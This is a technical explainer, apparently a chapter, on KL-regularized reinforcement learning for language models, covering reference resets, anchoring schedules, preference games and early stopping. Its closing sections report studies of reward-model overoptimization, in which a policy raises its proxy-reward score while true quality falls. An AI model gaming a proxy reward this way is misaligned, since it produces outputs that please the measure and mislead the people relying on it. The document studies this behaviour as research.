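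In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Replacing the fixed reference with a moving average raised its mean accuracy over seven datasets from 31.2 to 34.8 percent. The best setting, found together with an improved KL estimator, was c = 0.99 with one averaging step every ten training steps. At that rate the reference takes about a thousand training steps to close 63 percent of its gap to an unchanging policy, so in a run of a few hundred steps it would behave much like a fixed one. The gain could come from a more distant endpoint or a better path, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Zhang and Ba also found that training collapsed without a small positive β, so the penalty can be needed for stability even when it no longer fixes the endpoint.

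### Coverage collapse with a fixed reference

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a reason to use a moving reference despite the apparent loss of control. Its central quantity is *coverage*, the expected number of samples a policy needs to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. Training with REINFORCE, the plain gradient method on which GRPO builds, can be slow even when the base model already has good coverage.

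Under the theorem, for every target error ε up to 1/64 there is a problem with a single prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base coverage of at most 6, so the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Before REINFORCE settles within ε of the best possible reward on this problem, its coverage worsens to exp(c/√ε), where c is an unspecified constant. The number of steps is at least proportional to that coverage divided by both the learning rate and √ε. With c = 1, the coverage is about 3,000 at ε = 1/64 and 485 million at ε = 1/400. On the same problem, drawing 26 responses from the base model and keeping the best would yield an optimal response 99 percent of the time.

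The problem comes from how gradient ascent works on softmax probabilities. It changes each response's parameter in proportion to the response's current probability times its advantage over the average reward, so a common good response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a separate parameter for every response, and a learning rate of at most 0.2, so neither noise nor a limited network is the cause.

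Suppose the best response has probability 1/6 and reward 1, a decent one has probability 1/2 and reward 0.9, and a thousand poor ones with reward 0 share the remaining third. The average reward is 0.617. In the first gradient step, the decent response's parameter rises by 0.142 per unit of learning rate, while the best one's rises by only 0.064. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then subtracts 0.081 per unit of learning rate from both log-probabilities, so the best response becomes less likely even though the average reward goes up. Mirror descent can't make the best response less likely, because it multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) before rescaling, which gives the highest-reward response the largest factor.

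The KL penalty does not prevent coverage from collapsing, because its pull becomes noticeable only after the collapse. For training to end within ε of the best reward, β must be of order ε or smaller, since a stronger penalty would hold the policy too far from the optimum. A penalty that weak allows large detours along the way. It starts at zero and grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability has fallen. At β = 0.01, a response that has fallen to a millionth of its reference probability gets the equivalent of 0.14 in extra reward, and the gradient multiplies that by the response's tiny current probability.

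The tilted policy remains the only maximizer throughout, so coverage collapse counts here as a problem with speed, not with the endpoint. The distinction may not matter for a real run, because it learns only from the responses it samples.

A reset scheme can keep β at a constant size instead of tying it to ε. Each round's target is then close to the current policy, and progress accumulates over the rounds. If each round is solved exactly, the shortfall in reward after T rounds is at most β · log(C)/T, where C is the base coverage, and the probability of an optimal response never falls. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* extends this to approximate solutions. If every round ends close enough to its target, the shortfall is at most β · log(2C)/T, and for most prompts an optimal response stays at least half as probable as it was under the base model. For policies that adjust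 a linear layer on top of fixed features, resets reduce the number of gradient steps in the hard problem from exponential to roughly 1/ε³.

The theorem's requirement that each round end "close enough" to its target is strict. With β = 1, C = 6 and ε = 1/64, the theorem needs 160 rounds, each ending within a divergence of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ from its target. According to the paper, common practice is one to four gradient steps per round. Current recipes therefore fall outside the guarantee, although the mechanism may still help them.

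The guarantee is about maximum reward, and resetting the reference indefinitely means training no longer ends at the tilted policy. A developer who wants a tilted policy can limit the number of resets. Twenty-five fully solved rounds at β = 1 end at the tilted policy for β = 0.04, and each round is easy to solve because its penalty is stronger.

### The Kimi-style update

The Kimi shortcut from the last section also uses the latest policy as its reference. Xu and colleagues identify its added penalty as a chi-squared divergence, which averages (π/π_t − 1)² over responses drawn from the old policy π_t. The penalty's weight depends on the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large step size, the weight is about p(1 − p)/2, where p is the current success rate, and it stays at that level even when the KL weight 1/η goes to zero.

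Whether this changes the final limit can be read off the update. The shortcut multiplies each response's probability by a factor u that satisfies

log u + κ · u = η · (r − average reward)

with the same non-negative κ for all responses to the prompt. The left side rises with u, so a higher reward always brings a larger factor and equal rewards bring equal ones. Averaged over the old policy, the factors must equal 1, since the new probabilities have to sum to 1. The factor of the best responses is the largest, so it is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when every response that still has positive probability has the same reward. The best responses therefore never lose probability, and training can come to rest only when nothing else is left. Tied responses keep their original proportions. The limit is the base model restricted to its highest-reward responses, exactly as for the update without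 the shortcut.

The shortcut and the exact update differ only in the path they take, though sometimes widely. With η = 10 and starting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, two updates with the shortcut reduce A's probability to about 1 in 96,000, while two exact updates reduce it to 1 in 121 million. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* likewise proves that a version of the Kimi algorithm reaches near-maximal reward, with a bound on gradient steps that grows as ε^(−3.5) instead of ε^(−3).

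The same shortcut would change the endpoint if the reference never moved. If all responses came from the original model and β were 0.1, training would converge to the solution of that first update, with A at 0.09 instead of 0.0002. The extra penalty would then measure distance from the original model, so it would no longer be zero at the endpoint.

The runs that Xu and colleagues report are consistent with a coefficient that sets only the speed. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on mathematics problems. With the KL coefficient 1/η at 0.01, it averaged 42.6 percent on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and at 0.1 it averaged 44.0 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 gave 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6 percent. This is weak evidence, because competition scores are a coarse measure and the runs had a fixed length. The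 exact update, with its normalizer estimated from a few samples, was unstable in the same experiments, so the less exact method had a better chance of reaching the limit the two share.

### Anchoring at the sampler

When a model is training on long tasks with tools, an older copy of the policy, called the sampler, usually generates the responses. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the sampler as the reference, so it needs no separate reference model. For data from a given sampler, the target is that sampler's policy tilted with coefficient β, and training fits this target by regression on the sampler's own responses.

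With a single frozen sampler, β therefore sets the endpoint again. As training continues, newer copies replace the sampler, and the anchor moves. If each update fully solved its regression against a sampler k updates old, the log-odds of B would rise by 1/β over every k + 1 updates. The lag would slow the drift without limiting how far it goes, so β and the lag would both set only the pace.

Real batches mix responses from several versions of the policy. Each version defines its own target, and Zhang shows that the policy settles at a compromise between them that depends on the distribution of lags, even if the network can represent any policy. When a developer keeps training on a stored batch without collecting new data, that compromise is the endpoint, so the age of the data helps determine where training ends. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so the distance between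 the compromise and any single target in a real run remains unmeasured.

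## Fading references and preference games: which solution is reached

A constant β above zero keeps training from reaching the highest reward. Unlimited resets of the reference remove that limit, but the reference is then no longer fixed. A third option is to keep the reference fixed and let β fade to zero. The policy can then approach the highest reward, and if many policies achieve that reward, the reference may still determine which one training reaches.

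### Halpern's iteration

Take a map T that moves points around and never increases the distance between two of them. Mathematicians call such a map *nonexpansive*. The solutions are its fixed points, and there may be many. Applying T over and over need not find one. A rotation of the plane leaves only the centre in place, and every other point circles it forever. In 1967 Halpern proposed mixing a constant point u, the anchor, into every update:

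x_{k+1} = λ_k · u + (1 − λ_k) · T(x_k)

*Convergence analysis of the Halpern iteration with adaptive anchoring parameters* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the conditions on the weights λ_k under which the iteration converges for every nonexpansive map with a fixed point and every anchor. The weights must go to zero and their sum must be infinite. These two conditions are not quite sufficient, but they become so if the weights also never increase. The iteration then converges to the solution nearest the anchor, wherever it started.

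The simplest case is a map that leaves every point alone, so that every point is a solution. If the iteration starts away from the anchor, each update multiplies its distance to the anchor by 1 − λ_k. With λ_k = 1/(k+2), counting from k = 0, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Their product after n updates is 1/(n+1), so the iteration converges to the anchor. With λ_k = 1/(k+2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product falls only to 1/2, so the iteration converges to the point halfway between the start and the anchor. The weights go to zero in both cases, but their sum is infinite only in the first. A fading schedule can therefore determine which solution is reached.

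*Convergence rate of the Halpern iterations* (He and Dong, 2026) shows that, for any nonexpansive map, the effect of the starting point shrinks under the first schedule. After n updates, two runs with the same anchor but different starts are at most 1/(n+1) times as far apart as they began.

Starting at the anchor does not guarantee reaching the nearest solution if the weights have a finite sum. In one example from He and colleagues, the start and anchor are both the origin of the plane, and the solutions form a half-line that begins at the nearest solution, (0, 2). Weights that halve at every update lead to about (0.44, 2). These weights come from a rule that adapts them to the progress of the iteration. On the smallest of ten sets of regression problems, the rule needed 4,245 iterations, compared with 48,256 for the standard weights. The adaptive weights had a finite sum there too, so the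 faster method was not guaranteed to end at the nearest solution.

In *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization*, Chen (2026) derives Halpern's iteration from *Tikhonov regularization*, an older method that adds a small pull towards a chosen point, so that a problem with many solutions has exactly one, and then reduces the pull. The map (1 − λ_k) · T(x) + λ_k · u shrinks the distance between any two points to at most 1 − λ_k times its previous value, so it has a single fixed point. Halpern's update applies this map once. Each update closes part of the gap to the current regularized solution, while the falling weight moves that solution. Chen also covers a version that holds the weight constant for several updates before lowering it. A developer who trains at β, then at β/2, then at β/3, always with the same reference, does much the same with KL divergence as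 the distance.

### Annealing the KL coefficient

As β goes to zero, the tilted policy keeps only the best responses, in their reference proportions. Suppose B splits into two equally good responses, B1 with reference probability 0.15 and B2 with 0.05. They keep their 3 to 1 ratio and end at 0.75 and 0.25. Of all policies that give A no probability, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, 1.609. An even split has a divergence of 1.753, and putting all the probability on B1 gives 1.897. So the limit is again the solution nearest the anchor, but measured by KL divergence instead of ordinary distance.

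To see what an actual schedule does, let β_t be the coefficient at update t of the two-penalty update. Write d_t for the log-odds of B1 against B2, minus the same log-odds under the reference. The equal rewards cancel, which leaves

d_{t+1} = d_t / (1 + ηβ_t)

This is the simplest Halpern case again, with ηβ_t/(1 + ηβ_t) as the anchor weight. If training starts from the reference, d_0 is zero and stays zero under any schedule. The schedule matters when training starts from a different model, for example when a developer continues from a later checkpoint but penalizes distance from an older model.

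Suppose the starting policy gives B1 and B2 equal probability. With ηβ_t = 1/(t+1), the anchor weight is 1/(t+2), and the probabilities of B1 and B2 end at 0.75 and 0.25. With ηβ_t = 1/((t+1)(t+3)), the anchor weight is 1/(t+2)², and they end at 0.634 and 0.366. The probability of A goes to zero in both cases, so the two runs end with the same reward. If the β_t have an infinite sum, a constant step size η doesn't affect the limit. If the sum is finite, η helps set the final ratio of B1 to B2, so it is an endpoint setting.

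The policy also lags behind an annealed coefficient. If training starts from the reference with ηβ_t = 1/(t+1), the log-odds of B against A have risen by ηt/2 after t updates. The effective β is then 2/(ηt), about twice the current coefficient.

As β approaches zero, the reference determines which solution is reached only if the highest rewards are exactly tied. If B2 earned 1.01 instead of 1, B1 would be more probable than B2 only for β above about 0.009, and at β = 0.001, B2 would have more than 99.9 percent of the probability. Exact ties are common with pass/fail rewards but rare with learned reward models, which output a continuous score.

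### On-policy training without a penalty

Some recipes drop the KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that even without it, training on the model's own samples tends to favour, among the policies that solve a new task, those with a small KL divergence from the base model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up and placing objects. In some runs the model learned to imitate correct examples, and in others it was trained by reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost less of their ability on unrelated tests.

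The paper's smallest experiment closely resembles the tie between B1 and B2. A network labelled images of digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Divergence from the base model on the new task explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting across runs, compared with 71 percent for the language model. When the network was trained to imitate correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model's predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the solution a run reaches than on the training method.

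The experiments show that on-policy training ended closer to the base model than imitation did, but not that it ended at the closest solution. The models were also small by current standards. The theory behind the claim treats each round as discarding the wrong samples and refitting the policy to the rest. Like mirror descent, that procedure does not change the relative probabilities of tied responses.

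Plain gradient ascent does not reach the nearest solution. Its bias towards common responses, which can cause coverage collapse, also raises the probability of B1 relative to B2, although their rewards are equal. With exact gradients, very small steps and a separate parameter for every response, B1 has about 97 percent of the remaining probability by the time A is down to 1 percent, compared with 75 percent in the nearest solution. In the limit, the probability of B2 goes to zero. With any positive β held constant, the only optimum keeps the 3 to 1 ratio of B1 to B2. Plain gradient ascent therefore ends at a different solution when the coefficient is exactly zero than when it is tiny but positive. Language models share parameters between responses, so the size of this effect in them is an open question.

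### Preference games

So far, each response has had its own reward. But preferences across a population can be circular. Most people may prefer response 2 to response 1, response 3 to response 2, and response 1 to response 3. No single reward function can reproduce that pattern. A *preference game* uses pairwise comparisons instead. Two policies answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and each policy's payoff is its probability of winning. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither policy can win more often by changing on its own. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

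Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, use the regularized form of this game, in which each policy also pays β times its divergence from the reference. The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy there. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give the condition that it satisfies:

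π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats π) / β )

Here P(y beats π) is the probability that y wins against a response drawn from π. This is the tilted policy with the reward replaced by a win rate that depends on π itself.

Suppose three responses form a circle in which each always beats the one before it. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3. With β = 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.360, 0.384 and 0.256. The second response is now the most probable because it beats the response most probable under the reference. An opponent that always gave the second response would win 55 percent of the time against this equilibrium policy. As with a single reward, β and the reference determine the endpoint, and a smaller β brings it closer to the solution without the penalty.

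### Why unanchored steps cycle

Mirror descent in this game raises the probability of whatever beats the current policy. When response 1 is common, response 2 becomes more likely. Once response 2 is common, response 3 becomes more likely, and once response 3 is common, response 1 does again.

Near the equilibrium, each update rotates the policy's deviation from it and multiplies the size of that deviation by √(1 + η²/12), where η is the step size. This factor is above 1 for every step size, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. With η = 1, a full turn takes about 22 updates and leaves the policy about 2.4 times as far from the equilibrium as before. As *Magnetic Preference Optimization* points out, the average of all the policies along the way does converge, but to use it a developer would have to store and run many models.

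A fixed reference adds a pull that can outweigh the growth. With a uniform reference, the two-penalty update divides the factor by 1 + ηβ:

| η | Factor at β = 0 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.007 | 0.968 |
| 1 | 1.041 | 0.946 |
| 2.5 | 1.233 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 1.756 | 1.171 |

At a step size of η = 5, the policy still spirals away. Sokota and colleagues limit η to β/L², where L bounds how fast the payoffs change. This limit has no effect with a single fixed reward, but it matters in a game. Subtracting 1/2 from every win probability doesn't change the game and gives L = 1/2, so their guarantee covers step sizes up to 4β, or 0.4 at β = 0.1. In this example, the actual limit for small deviations is about 2.7.

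The condition on the step size matters most when β is small, because larger steps can no longer make up for a weak penalty. The largest step the guarantee allows shrinks in proportion to β, so the upper bound on the number of updates grows as 1/β². At β = 0.04 and a step size of η = 0.16, reducing the divergence a hundredfold takes at most about 720 updates.

### Nash learning from human feedback

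Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) brought preference games to fine-tuning in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, takes each mirror-descent step from a mixture of the current policy and the reference, and uses the same mixture as the opponent. The mixture is proportional to π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ). Zhou and colleagues list Nash-MD's error bound as the sum of a term that shrinks like (1 − ηβ)^T over T updates and a term of order η/β that more training does not remove.

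The second term arises because the update's fixed point depends on the step size η. A policy that the update leaves unchanged is the reference tilted by win rates against the mixture, which contains η. In the three-response game with β = 0.1 and the uneven reference, a step size of 1 moves the fixed point from probabilities of 0.360, 0.384 and 0.256 to 0.341, 0.409 and 0.250. The step size therefore affects where Nash-MD ends, although this effect vanishes as η goes to zero. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD leveled off at some distance from the regularized equilibrium.

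### Switching the anchor

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* seeks the equilibrium of the original game by repeatedly solving the regularized game and making the solution the new reference. Its theorem shows that if each round reaches its equilibrium exactly, every round strictly reduces the divergence of the original equilibrium from the policy, and the policies converge to that equilibrium. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the first round reduces this divergence from 0.145 to 0.015. Resetting the reference indefinitely concentrates the policy on the top-scoring responses when there is a single reward, but in a preference game it can lead to an even mixture of responses. In that game, β affects only how fast the policy converges.

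In *NashDreamer*, a September 2026 paper on learning games with hidden information, Holeček and Lisý write that, to the best of their knowledge, no convergence result exists for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet is switched or its weight annealed. Zhou and colleagues, however, say that the method in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* eventually converges to the original equilibrium.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The theorem concerns a sequence of exact equilibria, so it applies to any method that solves the inner games, including magnetic mirror descent. Holeček and Lisý accept the same kind of argument for regularized Nash dynamics, another method, which includes the penalty in the reward and periodically resets the reference.

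The remark is more accurate for runs that people can carry out. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* has a second theorem for resets after a set number of updates, but the proof lets that number go to infinity. Its third theorem, for approximate solutions, requires a smoothness condition that KL divergence does not meet where probabilities approach zero. Chen proves convergence for gradient steps with a fading anchor, but under ordinary distance and without the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. The setting also differs, because Holeček and Lisý study games with many decisions. Sokota and colleagues had no guarantee for the usual form of policy in such games, even with a fixed magnet.

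The number of updates between reference resets can determine whether training converges. In the three-response game with η = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy near the equilibrium converges to it if resets are seven or more updates apart, but spirals away if they are six or fewer updates apart.

The language-model version of *Magnetic Preference Optimization* departs further from its theorem. To save memory, it holds the opponent constant during each round, then replaces the opponent and reference together. Win rates against a constant opponent are a fixed reward, so a fully solved round ends at the old reference tilted by those win rates. This is one mirror-descent step on the original game with step size 1/β, the kind of update that cycles. In the three-response game at β = 0.1, each fully solved round would triple a small deviation from equilibrium, and shorter rounds would also increase it.

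The reported runs lasted three or four rounds, probably too few for cycling to show. In the safety experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters started with a harm score of 6.37 on one test set, where lower is safer. The score fell to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over three rounds, compared with −4.18 for training without self-play on the same number of prompts. Keeping the reference fixed gave clearly worse results. The paper presents this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. But a policy that moves further from the reference would score better on such a test whether or not it was approaching an equilibrium. A direct test would train an opponent to beat the final policy and report how often it wins.

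Sokota and colleagues ran something close to that test in four small card, dice and board games, where the best possible opponent can be computed. Both an annealed penalty and a trailing magnet brought the final policy towards the Nash equilibrium, and did so about as quickly as, or faster than, counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for such games. Switching and fading can evidently work, at least in games this small.

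### Extragradient steps

An *extragradient* method counters the cycling by taking a trial step, measuring the win rates there, and then using them to take the real step from the original point. In the three-response game with no penalty, this changes the growth factor to √(1 − η²/12 + η⁴/144), which is 0.961 at η = 1 and stays below 1 up to a step size of about 3.5. The trial step thus provides the stability that otherwise has to come from the anchor.

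Zhou and colleagues combine it with the KL penalty, so β and the reference still fix the endpoint. With exact win rates, each update multiplies the error by 1 − ηβ. Noise in the win rates doesn't change that rate, but it adds a floor to the error, which is higher when β is small. To come within ε of an equilibrium of the original game, they start from a uniform reference and set β to ε/(4 log N), where N is the number of possible responses. The number of updates needed then grows roughly as 1/ε. The theorem also requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1). This limit is useless in practice for a language model, because N counts every possible text.

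The methods were compared on a 2-billion-parameter model, with a second fine-tuned model as the judge. The best extragradient checkpoint beat the reference 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 for Nash-MD and 71.9 for *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. Yet *Magnetic Preference Optimization* beat Nash-MD in 50.8 to 53.6 percent of direct comparisons. Win rates against the reference, the usual way to report progress, can therefore rank two policies in the opposite order from a direct comparison.

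All these methods approach the original game more closely as β falls, but Nan and colleagues show that a small β can make learning much harder when the win rates come from samples. They study an iterative method that imitates mirror descent and learns only from responses drawn from its own recent policies. For a worst-case game, they prove that the number of samples must grow exponentially in 1/β before the policy gets close to equilibrium, because the important responses are so rare under the reference that the method almost never draws them. At β = 0.01, the method would still have at least a 50% chance of making no real progress after about nine billion samples. They remove the exponential dependence by training a separate policy to search for opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game.

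## Runs that stop before convergence: training length as a substitute for the KL coefficient

Developers usually stop training well before it converges, because the budget runs out or scores on a held-out test begin to fall. In these runs, the step size and the number of updates can affect the final model far more than the KL coefficient β does.

### The effective β of a stopped run

Without a reference penalty, t updates raise the log-odds of B by ηt in the two-response example, so the coefficient whose tilted policy the stopped run has reached is

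effective β = 1/(ηt)

Step size and number of updates affect where the run ends only through their product. Two hundred updates at η = 0.01 and twenty at η = 0.1 both give an effective β of 0.5 and bring B to 0.649.

With a reference penalty as well, the two-penalty update closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each time. For two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, this gives

log-odds shift after t updates = Δ · (1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−t)) / β

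With β = 0.05, η = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the shift after 200 updates is 1.90, compared with 2.00 for a run with no penalty and 20 at convergence. B has a probability of 0.626, whereas the tilted policy for β = 0.05 would give A a probability of about 1 in 121 million. Doubling β to 0.1 would lower the shift only to 1.81, while doubling the number of updates would raise it to 3.62.

| Updates | Shift without penalty | Shift at β = 0.05 | Effective β with the penalty |
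|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.526 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.87 | 0.127 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 12.64 | 0.079 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 19.00 | 0.053 |
| Limit | no limit | 20 | 0.05 |

Early in training, the effective β of the penalized run is close to 1/(ηt) + β/2. At 200 updates, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.025, so nearly all the restraint comes from stopping early.

With only two responses, any policy that favours B more than the reference does is a tilted policy for some β, so the match is trivial. With many responses, the match is not automatic, but it still holds. Starting from the reference, runs with and without the penalty both produce policies of the form π_ref · exp(s · r), where s is the same for all responses and grows as training continues. Both runs therefore pass through the same series of policies, but the penalty slows progress along it and eventually halts it.

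### When the coefficient starts to matter

How much the penalty changes the result depends on the product ηβt. The penalty has cut the shift by 37 percent when t equals 1/(ηβ), which is 2,000 updates in the example, but by only 5 percent at a tenth of that length. As a rule, β matters once the number of updates is comparable to 1/(ηβ). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the same time scale in continuous form. In natural-gradient training with good and bad answers, the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the reference at a rate of β times their distance from it.

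Coefficients in current use can make this time scale very long. At β = 0.001 and η = 0.01, 1/(ηβ) is 100,000 updates. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that at this β the tilted policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^1000, though they note that this describes the target, not how fast an optimizer reaches it. When they removed the KL penalty from GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over five benchmarks went from 59.87 to 60.27 percent; some benchmarks rose and others fell. This result is consistent with runs that ended long before β had much effect, although benchmark averages could also hide a real difference between the policies.

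Jia and colleagues also trained the model three times, with a reward difference between right and wrong answers of 5, 2 or 1 and a β of 0.001, 0.001 or 0.005, respectively. The target for each run, meaning the log-odds shift at the optimum, would be 5,000, 2,000 or 200. Runs with a larger target levelled off earlier, and the run with the smallest target learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. The runs probably could not have reached any of these targets. Before the KL penalty has much effect, the shift is roughly ηt times the reward difference, so a larger reward difference acts like a larger step size, which alone could explain the ordering. Adam, a common optimizer, complicates this explanation because it rescales gradients and would cancel much of a change in reward scale. Jia and colleagues say that the comparison does not isolate a cause or measure a limit.

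To apply the rule, a developer needs to know η, which is different from the learning rate in a configuration file. Jia and colleagues measure something closer to η. After each update, they recompute the probabilities of the responses in the batch. For each prompt, they take a response with the highest advantage (reward relative to the group) and one with the lowest, and record how much the log-odds between the two changed. For an exact mirror-descent step, that change divided by the difference in advantage is η. In real training, the ratio varies between pairs and can be negative.

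The same learning rate can move a model by very different amounts. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), 1.2-billion-parameter models trained with the AdamW optimizer ended further from their initial policy than those trained with Muon at the same learning rate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports an extreme case from models that pass their input through the same layers several times. In all four runs at a learning rate of one in a million, the divergence from the reference was still about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 updates, whereas in a successful run it grew from 0.013 to 0.084. One of the four was meant to test whether the method works on problems that the model rarely solves, but it couldn't show this either way because the policy had hardly moved.

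Training length, measured in epochs, also substitutes for a penalty in direct preference optimization, which learns from stored comparisons. Stopping training early does the same for image models.

### Why the match loosens for neural networks

The equality is exact because the average reward is linear in the response probabilities. For nonlinear objectives, theorists have proved approximate versions. *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* (Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2018) shows that the iterates of gradient descent and mirror descent stay close to the solutions of suitably penalized problems. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020) cites a bound for linear regression with infinitely small steps, where the expected error at time t is at most 1.69 times that of the solution with a squared penalty of weight 1/t.

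*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) matches T steps to a penalty weight of 1/(ηT), the same formula as the effective β. For gradient descent, the stopped solution does at least as well on the penalized objective with a quarter of that weight as the best solution does with the full weight. For mirror descent under KL divergence, the gap between the two weights grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In a language model, each possible response would be a dimension, so the guarantee would be very loose for long texts.

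These theorems also assume convexity, meaning that the objective has no separate valleys where a run could settle. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for a penalty to reproduce an optimizer's path, but only for convex problems. The reward of a neural network is neither a convex nor a concave function of its weights.

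Even without shared weights, stopping plain gradient ascent early does not match a single β across prompts. Suppose a model has a separate log-odds for each of two prompts, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01 before training. Gradient ascent changes each log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. With very small steps, the log-odds have risen by 1.86 for the first prompt and 0.104 for the second when ηt reaches 10. A converged penalized run would raise both by 1/β, so the effective β is 0.54 for the first prompt and 9.6 for the second.

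Early stopping also differs from a KL penalty because all prompts share the same weights. An update that helps with one prompt also changes the answers to others, sometimes without increasing reward. If the run lasts long enough, a KL penalty gradually undoes changes that increase divergence but not reward, while stopping early leaves them in place. The two methods can therefore produce different models at the same distance from the reference, and how much that matters is an empirical question.

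### Proxy and gold rewards: the 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. They studied *overoptimization*, in which training raises the score from an imperfect reward model while true quality falls. Measuring true quality would have required a great many human judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained the policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy had really improved.

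As the policy moved away from its initial version, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

fitted the reinforcement-learning runs well, where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A run that goes further scores better on the proxy and worse on what the proxy stands for.

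Most of these runs had no KL penalty, and their behaviour roughly matches the calculation for a run stopped before convergence. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with variance V, a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(s · r) has an average reward sV higher than the reference and a divergence from it of s²V/2. Without a penalty, s equals ηt after t updates, so the divergence should grow with the square of the number of updates, and the proxy score with the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues observed that the divergence grew approximately quadratically and that proxy scores eventually rose roughly with its square root.

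In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Plotted against KL divergence, the gold scores followed the same curve for every coefficient, but with a larger coefficient they leveled off earlier on it. Gao and colleagues concluded that the effect of the penalty on the gold score was "akin to early stopping". The exact theory predicts this if penalized runs and runs stopped early pass through the same policies.

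The proxy scores do not fit that explanation, because penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones at the same divergence, and identical policies would have had identical scores. In theory no policy at a given divergence has a higher proxy reward than the tilted policy, so some of the divergence in the unpenalized runs must have come from changes that added little proxy reward. The penalty seems to have reduced such changes. The additional proxy reward brought no additional gold reward. Because the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments.

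The researchers warned in the paper that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, most of which they had left at default values. In a public discussion afterwards, they said they had based the claim on curves that visibly overlapped, and had no data on how far an early-stopped model was from a penalized one at the same divergence. They had seen the effect in other environments, but had also seen other hyperparameters fail to produce it, and they were less confident in it than in the paper's other results.

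One reader in that discussion questioned whether the finding would hold as reward models improve. If a proxy were nearly as good as the gold model, anything that raised the proxy score at a given divergence would have to raise the gold score too, so penalties and early stopping should no longer be equivalent. The reply was a guess that the proxy advantage itself might disappear with better reward models. Runs with a strong penalty need many more updates to cover the same distance, and those updates might be exploiting the proxy's flaws. The worked example does show a difference in length, since a shift of 19 takes 1,900 updates without the penalty and about 6,000 with it, but what happens during the additional updates remains unexplained.

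Even the runs with no KL penalty had some restraint, because they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. In the exact theory, this restraint affects only the speed of training. Gao and colleagues noted that it made the divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly, but they could not say why it appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that divergence.

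### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments support parts of this picture and contradict others. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), PPO and a method that learns the value of each token produced very similar curves of reward against final divergence as the KL coefficient varied, so the coefficient again selected a point on a common curve. But the reward plotted was the one the models were trained on, and the experiment did not compare changing the penalty with changing the stopping time.

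*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy to responses like those the reward model was trained on. Under KL penalties, the gold score rose consistently only near the initial policy. The other method moved further from it without overoptimization. So a different kind of restraint can change the curve of gold score against divergence.

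The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) disagrees more directly with the 2022 result. It states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though the model may need more training steps to reach that divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the additional steps did not improve the gold score.

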